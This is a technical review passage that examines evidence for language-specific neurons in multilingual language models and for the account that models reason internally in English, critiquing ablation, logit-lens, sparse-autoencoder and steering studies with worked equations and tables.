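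The distribution-aware study controlled for the size of the disturbance. Its researchers replaced each selected neuron's activation with that neuron's average over the other languages, which is usually a more natural value than zero. They then shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons, the same number in each layer, by the same number of standard deviations. Changing the random neurons raised the loss by 0.013 on average, both in the target language and in the others. Changing the selected neurons raised it by 1.198 in the target language and 0.006 in the others. So in this experiment, the damage depended on which neurons the researchers changed, not just on how far they shifted the activations.

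None of these controls shows that the selected neurons are *sufficient* for a language. A model could fail in French after losing a hundred neurons even if the selection method missed thousands of others that it needs for French. Hanna and colleagues prefer to look for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task when the rest of the model receives activations from a misleading prompt. They required each circuit to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. An equivalent test for French would keep the French neurons intact, disrupt the rest and check whether the model could still write French. The model would probably fail, because writing French also depends on neurons that all languages share.

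### Does the measure of importance decide the result?

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for Chinese and English neurons in 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their main measure of importance multiplies a neuron's activation $a$ by the gradient of the prediction loss, and averages the size of the result:

$$\text{importance} = \text{mean}\left|\,a \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a}\right|$$

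The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with a neuron's activation, so multiplying the two estimates how much the loss would change if the activation went to zero. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.005. One with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.1, so it ranks higher despite being less active.

Wu and colleagues used 32 sentences per language to select neurons, zeroed the top-ranked ones, and measured the loss on 12 other sentences per language. Removing the Chinese-selective neurons raised the loss significantly more on Chinese than on English in all 17 models. The gap ranged from 1.0 in Qwen3-14B to 9.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the English-selective neurons raised the loss significantly more on English than on Chinese in only five models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the English gap was −4.2, meaning the loss rose more on Chinese, but this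 difference was not statistically significant.

Greater fragility of Chinese in these models could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose that removing either language's neurons hurts that language by an extra amount $s$, and that any damage hurts Chinese by $f$ more than English. The Chinese gap is then $s + f$ and the English gap is $s - f$. For Llama-3.1-70B, with gaps of 8.8 and −4.2, this gives $s = 2.3$ and $f = 6.5$. Adding the two gaps cancels $f$, and Wu and colleagues found that the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. The positive sum is better evidence for language-specific neurons than the Chinese result alone, because a general weakness in Chinese can't explain it.

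Wu and colleagues also tried a second ranking in nine of the models, based on how much a neuron's activation differs between the two languages. With this ranking, the Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven models. By these counts the asymmetry disappears, although they describe it as flipping. A researcher who used only the first ranking might conclude that most models have Chinese neurons but no English ones, which the second ranking doesn't support. The results may differ because the neurons that most influence English predictions also serve other languages, while those that are far more active on English than on Chinese do not.

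The audit is limited by its test set of only twelve sentences per language. The researchers also zeroed the neurons, so the objection about unusual states applies here too. They suggest further checks with larger test sets and with activations replaced by averages rather than zeros.

### Selecting neurons by their relevance to the output

*CRANE*, a preprint from January 2026, responds to the first objection by selecting neurons for their contribution to the model's predictions. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that starts with the model's output score and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, working backward one layer at a time. The total stays the same at every step:

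$$\sum R^{(l)} = \sum R^{(l-1)}$$

Here $R^{(l)}$ stands for the relevance scores in layer $l$, with one score per neuron for each text. A neuron that fires strongly but does not influence the output should score close to zero.

The method then examines how a neuron's relevance $R$ varies over many texts in one language, using a statistic called kurtosis:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(R-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

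where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values are close together and a few are extreme. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron's relevance is 1 on one French text in a hundred and 0 on all others, its kurtosis is about 98. If its relevance is 1 on half of the texts and 0 on the other half, its kurtosis is 1. *CRANE* normalises these values within each layer and looks for neurons whose kurtosis is high in the target language and low in the others.

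Kurtosis is an odd way to look for neurons that a language needs. Its formula removes the mean and the scale, so a neuron that is highly relevant to every French text can score lower than one that is slightly relevant to a few. *CRANE* uses kurtosis only to find candidates, then zeroes them to test whether the language needs them. The table gives the results in Llama-2-7B as percentages of correct answers. Each random set has the same budget as the set for the language in brackets.

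| Neurons zeroed | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random (English) | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random (Chinese) | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random (Vietnamese) | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Vietnamese is the best case for the method. Zeroing the neurons it selects for Vietnamese lowers the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points, the English score by 10.6 and the Chinese score by 6.5. *CRANE* summarises such results with the harmonic mean of two fractions. The first is the target language's drop divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in any other language, here 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58. The second is the target language's drop divided by its original score, here 14.9/37.2, or 0.40. The harmonic mean is 0.47, compared with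 0.06 for the random neurons and zero for LAPE's.

Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score by 1.6 points, while zeroing the matching random set lowers it by 3.0. This contradicts the preprint's claim that its method beats the random baseline in every setting.

The English result also looks weaker when measured against the 25% score expected from guessing. By this measure, zeroing the English neurons hurts performance in Chinese and Vietnamese more than in English. It removes about 53% of the model's margin above guessing in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese.

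*CRANE* concludes that neurons are "language-selective but non-exclusive", meaning that they contribute more to one language but also take part in processing that several languages share. The Vietnamese results fit this description, especially in the chat version of Llama-2-7B. When the researchers zeroed the Vietnamese neurons they had found in the base model, the chat model's score on Vietnamese reading fell from 40.7% to 28.7%, while its score on the English exam fell only from 47.2% to 44.3%. The evidence for Chinese is much weaker, and the preprint tests only three languages in one model family.

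### Comparing whole distributions of activations

Some neurons distinguish languages clearly but cannot pass LAPE's test. Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly between 3 and 5 on French tokens, and evenly between 1.2 and 3.2 on tokens in each of six other languages. Its activation is positive on every token, so its firing probability is 1 in all seven languages and its entropy is 1.95, the maximum. LAPE therefore ranks it among the least language-specific neurons, even though any activation above 3.2 must come from a French token.

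*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* proposes a method that can select such a neuron. For each pair of languages, it measures how much the distributions of activations overlap:

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\left(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\right)dv$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. In the example, French and any other language share the range from 3 to 3.2, where both densities are 0.5, so their overlap is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Any two of the other languages have an overlap of 1.

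The method then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. Separating French from the other six gives a largest overlap of 0.1. Any other division would separate two languages with identical distributions, which have an overlap of 1. The smaller group, here just French, becomes the neuron's candidate language set. The method keeps the neuron if its largest overlap between groups is below a threshold, which the researchers set at the lowest 1% in the main experiments. Because the smaller group can contain several languages, the method can also find neurons that Chinese and Japanese share.

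Average precision could also select this neuron, so the distribution-aware method answers a weakness of LAPE rather than of every earlier rule.

The less extreme cases may matter more in practice. The French neurons that the new method finds in Llama-3.1-8B have an average activation of 1.13 on French and −0.03 on other languages. A neuron that stays near zero in other languages will be slightly positive on some of their tokens, and LAPE counts each positive value as a full activation. If the neuron fired on 98% of French tokens and weakly on 30% of tokens in each of six other languages, its entropy would be 1.81, probably too high for LAPE to select it.

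With Wikipedia text, the new method's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron as LAPE's, averaged over seven languages. With a set of translated sentences, they did 5.4 times as much. Damage per neuron can favour a smaller set, because the best neurons come first in the ranking. But when both methods used the same number of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's selectivity (the damage to target languages divided by the damage to others) was still 4 to 8 times as high. The damage to others is often close to zero, so small differences in it can change this ratio greatly.

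The size of the advantage also depends on how the researchers disable the neurons. The main experiments replace activations with the average over the other languages, while LAPE's usual test sets them to zero. The table compares the rise in loss on Wikipedia text in Llama-3.1-8B.

| | LAPE (4,587 neurons) | Distribution-aware (2,972 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over seven languages, activations replaced | 0.57 | 1.20 |
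| Average over seven languages, activations zeroed | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| English, activations replaced | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| English, activations zeroed | 0.004 | 0.011 |

When the neurons are zeroed, the new method does slightly less total damage than LAPE, and its advantage in damage per neuron falls from 4.9 times to about 2.4 times.

English accounts for much of the difference. The English neurons that the new method selects have an average activation of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in other languages. Zero is close to their normal value in English, so zeroing them changes little, although the usual worry about zeroing is that it changes too much. Replacing the activations with 0.69 instead gives the model values typical of other languages.

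It is debatable whether the model needs these neurons for English in the ordinary sense. The damage comes from raising activations that are usually low on English text, so the model's performance in English depends on their staying low. Many of these neurons could equally be called neurons for non-English text.

A steering test supports this reading. The researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B switch from English to six other languages by setting the English neurons to their average over the other languages and the target language's neurons to their usual values. This produced the target language in 75% of outputs when they used the English neurons with a negative average on English text, 15% when they used those with a positive average, and 1% when they used LAPE's neurons. LAPE's neurons worked better for steering into English, at 97% compared with 71% for the neurons with a negative average.

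The new method finds only 27 neurons specific to Chinese alone, and changing them has almost no effect. Another 232 neurons are specific to Chinese and Japanese together, and changing those raises the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. If we searched only for neurons specific to a single language, we would wrongly conclude that Chinese relies on hardly any language-specific neurons.

Changing a language's own neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also made the model less accurate on tasks in that language. Reading comprehension accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 points, about 22% of the margin above guessing, with no average change in the other languages. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by an average of 9.4 points, compared with 0.2 in the other languages. These neurons therefore contribute specifically to their own language, but the model keeps most of its ability in that language without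 them.

### Is a neuron the right unit?

All these methods assume that a neuron is a sensible unit to study. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, question this because a neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, a phenomenon called superposition. They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few directions from a large set. For a residual vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

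$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f$ is much longer than $x$, but training keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the residual stream. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ should be close to $x$.

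Deng and colleagues ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in the others. In most languages, one feature scored far higher than the rest, and in some a second also scored high.

This score measures activity, so it doesn't escape the first objection. To test whether the model needs the features, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the residual stream:

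$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\mathsf{T}}x$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing a language's top two features raised the loss much more in that language than in others, by an amount that varied greatly between layers. In some layers, removing both French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. One explanation is that either feature can partly compensate when the other is removed. For Spanish and Japanese, the combined effect was about equal to the sum.

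The features aren't exclusive to one language either. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it affects both languages. Deng and colleagues leave English out of most of their analysis because it often behaves differently from other languages, so their results don't resolve the uncertainty about English neurons.

A feature can represent the language of the surrounding text even when the current word belongs to another language. When Deng and colleagues put Spanish text before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun, and the French or Korean feature became less active. Both changes were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

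Language information can also be spread over many neurons with slight preferences, which makes it hard to remove. If 1,000 neurons each move the residual stream vector 0.01 units toward French, together they move it 10 units, and removing any ten changes the total by only 1%. Researchers can still find the French direction by subtracting the average vector for another language from the average for French. Deng and colleagues added a difference of this kind at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to make it continue a text in a different language. This worked 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the language. When they applied the change in three layers, but only on tokens where the original language's features were active, the success rate rose for eight of the nine languages, to as much as 97%.

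Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast for concepts such as Paris. Forcing the single most selective neuron to a fixed value degraded the text without introducing the concept, while adding a direction based on many neurons did introduce it.

Some languages seem to depend more than others on a small set of neurons. Armstrong and colleagues zeroed increasing shares of Mistral-7B's neurons, starting with those most selective for Chinese. Zeroing the first 0.5% raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats, the first 2% by 8.58 and the first 5% by 9.03, so a small group accounted for most of the effect. In all three models they tested, the damage to English built up more slowly than the damage to Chinese or Spanish, which suggests English relies on a larger and more diffuse set of neurons.

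## What does the translate-reason-translate account claim?

In most experiments so far, methods that find clear sets of French or Chinese neurons have found few for English, or have found neurons whose removal barely harms the model's English. The translate-reason-translate account would explain this, because a model that turns every question into something like English would use its English neurons for every language.

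The idea is older than the neuron studies. Models often answer better when they first translate a question into English, and many people assumed that they did the same internally. Wendler and colleagues cite a 2023 news story that described a language model as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment. They tested whether anything inside Llama-2 matched that description.

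### English in the middle layers of Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 prompts that each have one obvious next word. A translation prompt contains four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. In a repetition prompt, the model has to copy a Chinese word, and in a cloze prompt, it has to fill in the word missing from a short description. They chose Chinese words that are a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary and whose English translations are also single tokens. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English translation.

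The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B translating into Chinese. Token energy, explained below, measures how closely the model's internal state lines up with the vectors for output words.

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Token energy | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

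A uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits, so the lens reveals almost no preference among tokens in the first half of the model. The distribution then narrows to the equivalent of two to four equally likely tokens, with the English word the most likely. The Chinese word overtakes it only near the end. The same sequence appears in the smaller Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, and with German, French and Russian.

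The one exception among these languages is Chinese on the repetition task, where it rises together with English or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may be responsible, since all their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. Their Estonian test counts against this explanation, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers on the repetition task, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

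The lens shows what the model is about to output. In the translation task, the probability of the French word stays at zero because French is never the expected answer. The results therefore show an English version of the *answer* before the Chinese one, but they are not direct evidence that the model translated the *question* into English, which is the first step of the account.

### A concept space that leans toward English

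Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to the words of other languages because the model saw so much English in training. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and then starts again from the English word.

A simplified example shows how the lens can decode a state as English even when the state contains no English. Suppose that one direction in the residual stream stands for the concept of a flower and another for language, with Chinese on the positive side. Let the output vector for "flower" be (0.9, −0.4) and the one for "花" be (0.6, 0.8). The lens scores a word by multiplying each entry of the state by the matching entry of the word's vector and adding the results. A middle-layer state of (1, 0), which holds the concept but no language, gives "flower" a score of 0.9 and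 "花" a score of 0.6. "Flower" scores higher only because its vector has the larger concept component. If later layers turn the state to (0.6, 0.8), the score for "flower" drops to 0.22 and the score for "花" rises to 1.

Their evidence for this reading is the token energy. If $u_t$ is the output vector for token $t$ and $h$ is the state at some layer, then

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

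The numerator measures how well the state lines up with output words, and the denominator measures how well output words line up with one another. In the middle layers $E$ is about 0.2, so the state's squared alignment with output words is about 4% of the squared alignment between two output words. Most of the state points in directions that don't affect the choice of the next word, so the model could use these directions for context, the target language or the concept itself.

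This is evidence that the state holds more than an English word, but it doesn't settle what the English part is. In the last layers, where the model is about to write a Chinese word, the token energy $E$ reaches only 0.3, or 9% when squared. A state can evidently hold a definite word and still have low token energy, so the middle layers could hold the English word along with much else.

### MWork

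Zhao and colleagues started from a cruder observation. They gave two models a range of non-English questions, decoded each layer's states into tokens, and counted how many were English. Most tokens were non-English in the early layers, English in the middle and non-English again at the end. This method covers ordinary questions instead of single words, but it doesn't check whether an English token is related to the answer. The early-layer counts are also doubtful, because the top token may be little more than noise if the lens's prediction there is as close to uniform as Wendler and colleagues found.

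From this pattern they proposed the multilingual workflow, or MWork, which has three stages:

1. *Understanding.* The first layers convert the question from its original language into a common form.
2. *Task-solving.* The middle layers solve the problem. Attention does the reasoning, in English, and the feed-forward blocks supply facts, drawing on knowledge from many languages.
3. *Generation.* The last layers produce the answer in the language of the question.

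According to MWork, the early layers turn the French question about the capital of the United Kingdom into something close to English. Attention then combines "capital" with "United Kingdom", and feed-forward blocks supply London, which the model may have learned from French text. The last layers translate this into "Londres".

Zhao and colleagues describe the common form in two ways. In some passages they say the model converts the question into English, and in others they say it unifies "diverse linguistic features" into one representation, which need not be English.

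Zhao and colleagues infer that in the middle stage, attention relies on English while the feed-forward blocks retain knowledge from several languages. They base this on earlier studies, which linked attention to reasoning and feed-forward blocks to stored facts, and on PLND's neuron counts, which fall in the attention of the middle layers but not in the feed-forward blocks. The counts alone can't establish this, because the attention count would also fall if attention used representations not tied to any language, and the feed-forward count may stay level because of neurons that every language needs.

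The U-shaped distribution that Tang and colleagues found seemed to support the account independently, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as consistent with the three stages. On this reading, language-specific neurons in the early and late layers do the converting, and the middle layers need few of them because the languages have already merged. But the U shape doesn't show which form the languages merge into. Middle-layer neurons that process English words would fire for every language, as would neurons that process concepts, so LAPE would exclude both.

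### Four parts instead of three

Zhang and colleagues divide the process further, using their three groups of neurons in MistralMathOctopus: those specific to one language, those related to several, and those general to all ten.

| Part | Specific and related neurons | General neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the input | Many | Few |
| Reasoning in a shared semantic space | Almost none | Most of the active neurons |
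| Conversion to an output language | Many again | Fewest |
| Output to the vocabulary, in the last layer | Total rises, but the two groups move in opposite directions | Most |

MWork treats everything after the reasoning as a single stage. Zhang and colleagues split this stage because the number of language-specific neurons peaks and then declines within it, unlike the numbers of neurons in the other two groups. The number of general neurons is lowest during the conversion and reaches a maximum in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this maximum may come from the vocabulary, which all languages share.

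Their choice of text may contribute to this. They selected neurons from the model's answers to mathematics problems, which are full of digits and operators that look the same in every language, so a last-layer neuron that helps to write "=" or "12" would count as general. The pattern also appeared in a second mathematics model and on a second set of problems, but neither test removes this possibility because both still used mathematics. Selecting the neurons from ordinary prose would remove it.

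### Four claims under one name

Researchers often treat the account as a single claim, but at least four are in circulation, and they predict different things.

| Version | What the middle layers hold | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| English words | The answer in English, which later layers translate | Ambiguous English words cause errors even in tasks that contain no English |
| English-leaning concepts | Concepts shared by all languages, but closer to English words than to others | The lens shows English, while distinctions that English lacks survive |
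| Dominant-language scaffold | A shared space that the lens can read in whichever language dominates training | The lens shows Chinese in a mostly Chinese model and no clear language in a balanced one |
| Separate routes | A different region for each language | Translations are no more alike than unrelated sentences, and a change made in one language has no effect in another |

Later papers tend to blur these readings. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) credits Wendler and colleagues with showing that Llama translates French into English before translating it into Chinese, the reading that Wendler and colleagues argued against. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) writes of implicit translation into "English-like conceptual representations", which merges the ideas of English words and English-leaning concepts. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* assumes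 that the English region of the model is the shared semantic space and uses English as its reference point throughout, so its experiments can't test that assumption.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes the dominant-language version. Its name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from sight, hearing and other senses. In a language model, the hub would be a shared space in the middle layers where inputs with the same meaning lie close together, whatever their language. "Scaffolded" here means only that the space can be partly interpreted in the dominant language using the logit lens.

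They state the hypothesis as two inequalities. Let $M(a)$ be the model's middle-layer state for a Chinese sentence, $M(b)$ the state for its English translation and $M(u)$ the state for an unrelated English sentence. A shared space requires

$$\mathrm{sim}(M(a), M(b)) > \mathrm{sim}(M(a), M(u))$$

and an English scaffold requires that, while the model reads Chinese,

$$p_{\text{lens}}(\text{next word in English}) > p_{\text{lens}}(\text{next word in Chinese})$$

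A model can satisfy the first inequality without the second. It would then have a shared space that the lens can't read as English.

### Does the training mix change the language?

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested the first inequality on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models: Llama-2, Llama-3, the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2, and BLOOM. In all four, the representations of translations were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues' similarity curve lacked this comparison with unrelated sentences. The result also weakens the link between the account and the U shape, because BLOOM represents translations similarly even though LAPE finds hardly any language-specific neurons in its early layers.

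When Llama-3 read 1,000 passages of Chinese Wikipedia, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from layer 17 until layer 31, close to the end of the model. When Baichuan-2 read English, its middle layers looked more Chinese than English. BLOOM's middle layers had no clear language, and their nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.

These three results fit the dominant-language version well. They also show that Wendler and colleagues' English-leaning concepts may be a special case of that version, since the English bias is attributed to the amount of English in training. Zhao and colleagues similarly report that Chinese became the main language for reasoning and knowledge in Chinese Llama, an adapted model.

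*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) complicates the account by comparing three models with 13 billion parameters: Llama-2, Swallow (Llama-2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese) and LLM-jp, whose training text was half English and half Japanese. When the output language was Japanese, the lens showed English in the middle layers of Llama-2 and a mixture of English and Japanese in those of Swallow. LLM-jp showed almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.

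Zhong and colleagues then tested French and Chinese, which made up little or none of the Japanese models' training text. In LLM-jp, the middle layers looked more Japanese when the output was Chinese and more English when it was French. A single dominant language can't account for this, because the same model shifts between two depending on the target. In Swallow's translations between French and Chinese, however, the middle layers looked more Japanese when the target was French. They could not explain this exception with confidence, and their dataset has only 166 sets of words.

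They also asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the school year begins in Japan. The middle layers first showed answers that fitted the culture of the latent language, then moved toward the right answer for the target language. If this holds beyond their small set of questions, the latent language affects the content of a model's intermediate answers as well as the words the lens decodes.

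### Shared concepts or separate routes?

Wu, Yu and colleagues contrast their account with the separate-routes version, in which a model could process each language in its own region of its internal space. To test whether the shared space affects the output, they took the difference between Llama-3's internal states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. If the routes were strictly separate, this English pair would not have changed the sentiment of the continuation. It changed the sentiment about as well as a Spanish or Chinese pair did, with little loss of fluency.

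Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to ask whether a model represents a concept independently of its language. If it does, the state for "book" in language $i$ is a sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_i$, and averaging over $k$ languages leaves the concept intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

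Dumas and colleagues averaged Llama-2-7B's internal states for a word such as "book" across prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then inserted the average into a prompt that asked the model to translate a different word from French into Chinese. If concept and language can't be separated, this average should be a mixture that the model can't use. The model wrote the Chinese for "book", and with a higher probability than when they inserted the state from one language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages produced no such increase, so the increase came from mixing languages. They found the same effect in several other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya 23, which was designed to be multilingual.

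This is strong evidence against separate routes for simple nouns, but it doesn't show that the shared concept is free of English. If the model had already turned all five words into the English "book", their average would also be "book", and the experiment would still succeed. The additive form also explains how Martins and Dunn could recover a language signal from every layer even if the concept is shared, because the model keeps $z_i$ alongside $z_C$. Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only simple concepts, and that concepts and languages could be entangled in subtler ways.

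A researcher could test whether a model passes through English words or concepts by using two meanings that share one English word. French has "ressort" for a metal spring and "printemps" for the season, and German has "Feder" and "Frühling". A model that passes through the English word "spring" should sometimes translate "ressort" as "Frühling". If it passes through a concept, it should keep the two meanings apart, even if the lens shows "spring" for both.

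Models may still use both shared and separate regions, which would be a weaker form of separate routes. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that larger models make more use of separate regions, while smaller models have to work mainly in the shared region. Models were also less likely to share knowledge between languages when their predictions came from the separate regions. On this view, a large model's extra capacity could make it less consistent across languages.

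*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) goes further and calls models "locally monolingual". GPT and Gemini answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. Accuracy was also lower when both the question and the model's thinking were in English. But these results compare answers and don't measure internal states. A Korean name may be a better cue than its English spelling for a fact the model learned from Korean text, even if all later processing takes place in a shared space.

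### English that the model writes down

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language. This is different from using English in the middle layers. Each English token the model writes passes back through all the layers, and the written text doesn't show what form those layers use.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied written translation and reasoning in AI agents that could call a translation tool. Removing the tool made the agents' behaviour less consistent across languages, especially in models that had used it more. Telling two models to reason in the language of the task had little effect. Gemma reasoned in a non-Latin script in 0.79% of the relevant runs and Sarvam in 0.08%. The paper describes this as the behavioural counterpart of the findings by Wendler's and Zhao's groups, but the language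 a model writes in does not imply the language it uses internally, or the reverse. A model could write English reasoning while its middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language, or write French reasoning while the lens shows English.

*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) connects the two levels more directly. Its researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. With enough training data, the non-English versions performed only 1.9% to 3.5% worse on average than the English one. The researchers then replaced the middle layers of each non-English version with those of the English one. This closed most of the remaining gap, and the models still wrote their reasoning in the original language. Middle layers trained on English reasoning can therefore improve reasoning written in another language,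 which would not be possible if the languages used strictly separate routes. However, all the versions started from the same base model, so their layers were probably already compatible.

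## Do experiments on separate layers confirm the three stages?

MWork assigns each stage to its own layers, so switching off neurons in one group of layers should impair that group's stage. If the French neurons in the early layers are switched off, a model should misread French questions but not English ones, and if those in the last layers are switched off, it should have trouble writing French. Zhao and colleagues tested such predictions in Vicuna and Mistral, which have 32 layers each. They assigned the first 8 layers of Vicuna to understanding and the last 2 to generation, and in Mistral the first 6 and the last 3. The layers in between, 22 in Vicuna and 23 in Mistral, are the task-solving layers.

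### Four tasks and one index

Each task stands for one function in the account: reading comprehension (XQuAD) for understanding, school mathematics (MGSM) for reasoning, commonsense questions (X-CSQA) for knowledge, and one-sentence summaries (XLSum) for generation. For each language, Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons that PLND selects for it in a given group of layers, then tested the model in that language and in English. They averaged the changes over the languages and subtracted one average from the other:

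$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{Eng}} - \Delta_{\text{n-Eng}}$$

Suppose English falls from 57 to 56 while the other languages fall from 54 to 46. The changes are −1 and −8, so the index is 7. They take a high index to mean that the neurons are language-specific and that the model relies heavily on them for the task.

The table gives the changes in points, recalculated from the scores before and after each intervention.

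| Task | Selected neurons switched off in | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Early layers | −1.0 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| Reading | Middle layers | −16.6 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.6 |
| Reading | Last layers | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | Early and last layers | −2.3 | −4.8 | −2.0 | −8.2 |
| Mathematics | Middle layers | −13.2 | −9.7 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
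| Knowledge | Middle layers, attention only | −24.1 | −9.2 | −10.5 | −8.6 |
| Knowledge | Middle layers, feed-forward only | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| Summaries | Last layers | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

A few of these changes differ from the ones printed in the paper. For English in the first row, the paper gives Vicuna's loss as 0.5, apparently because a 0.2-point gain in one of the three underlying results was recorded as 2.0. It also gives 15.9 instead of 16.6 in the second row and 1.1 instead of 0.9 in the last. These errors don't change the pattern.

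The first row is the best evidence for the account. In both models, switching off a language's early neurons lowered that language's score by 7 to 8 points on average and the English score by about 1, while switching off random neurons in the same layers changed either score by at most a point. The early layers therefore contain neurons that matter much more for other languages than for English. But every version of the account predicts this, and so does the idea of separate routes, because a model has to process French spelling and grammar somewhere, whatever form it converts them into.

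The evidence for a generation stage is much weaker. Switching off neurons in the last layers lowered the summarisation scores by only 0.9 and 1.5 points, and lowered the reading test scores by about as much. Switching off the selected neurons in all layers had made summarisation collapse, so most of that damage must begin before the last two or three layers. Zhao and colleagues did not test summarisation with only the early or only the middle neurons off, because they considered the role of those layers already verified. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that the last layers matter more for writing than the others do. The paper also doesn't report how many summaries came out in English, though a failure of the generation stage alone should produce English summaries.

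The knowledge test shows that the index measures how selective the damage is, and is a poor guide to how much the task depends on a given part of the model. The index is highest for the feed-forward neurons, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that these supply knowledge from many languages. The effect is small but consistent. In all ten combinations of model and language, the language whose feed-forward neurons they switched off lost more performance than English did. Yet in Vicuna, switching off the attention neurons lowered performance in the other languages more than four times as much as switching off the feed-forward neurons did. The index is low for the attention neurons only because English fell even further.

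The index uses percentage points instead of proportions, so it also depends on the starting scores. When middle-layer neurons were turned off in Vicuna's mathematics test, the score fell from 20.4% to 7.2% in English and from 13.1% to 3.4% in the other languages. The index is negative, as though the effect were larger in English, but the score fell by 65% in English and by 74% in the other languages.

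### Does damage to English show that the model reasons in English?

The main argument that models reason in English is based on Vicuna's reading scores. Switching off middle-layer neurons selected for other languages lowered its scores in English as much as in those languages. Zhao and colleagues infer that models rely on English in the task-solving layers.

A simpler explanation is that PLND, which never compares languages, selected neurons that every language needs. In the most extreme case, removing the Spanish neurons roughly halved both the Spanish and the English score. Removing the German neurons lowered the German score by 8.6 points and the English score by 9.2, and removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 10.3 and the English score by 12.5. These neurons are hardly specific to one language. Equal damage to all languages could mean that they process English words,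 process concepts that all languages share, or do something that has little to do with language, such as finding the relevant part of a passage.

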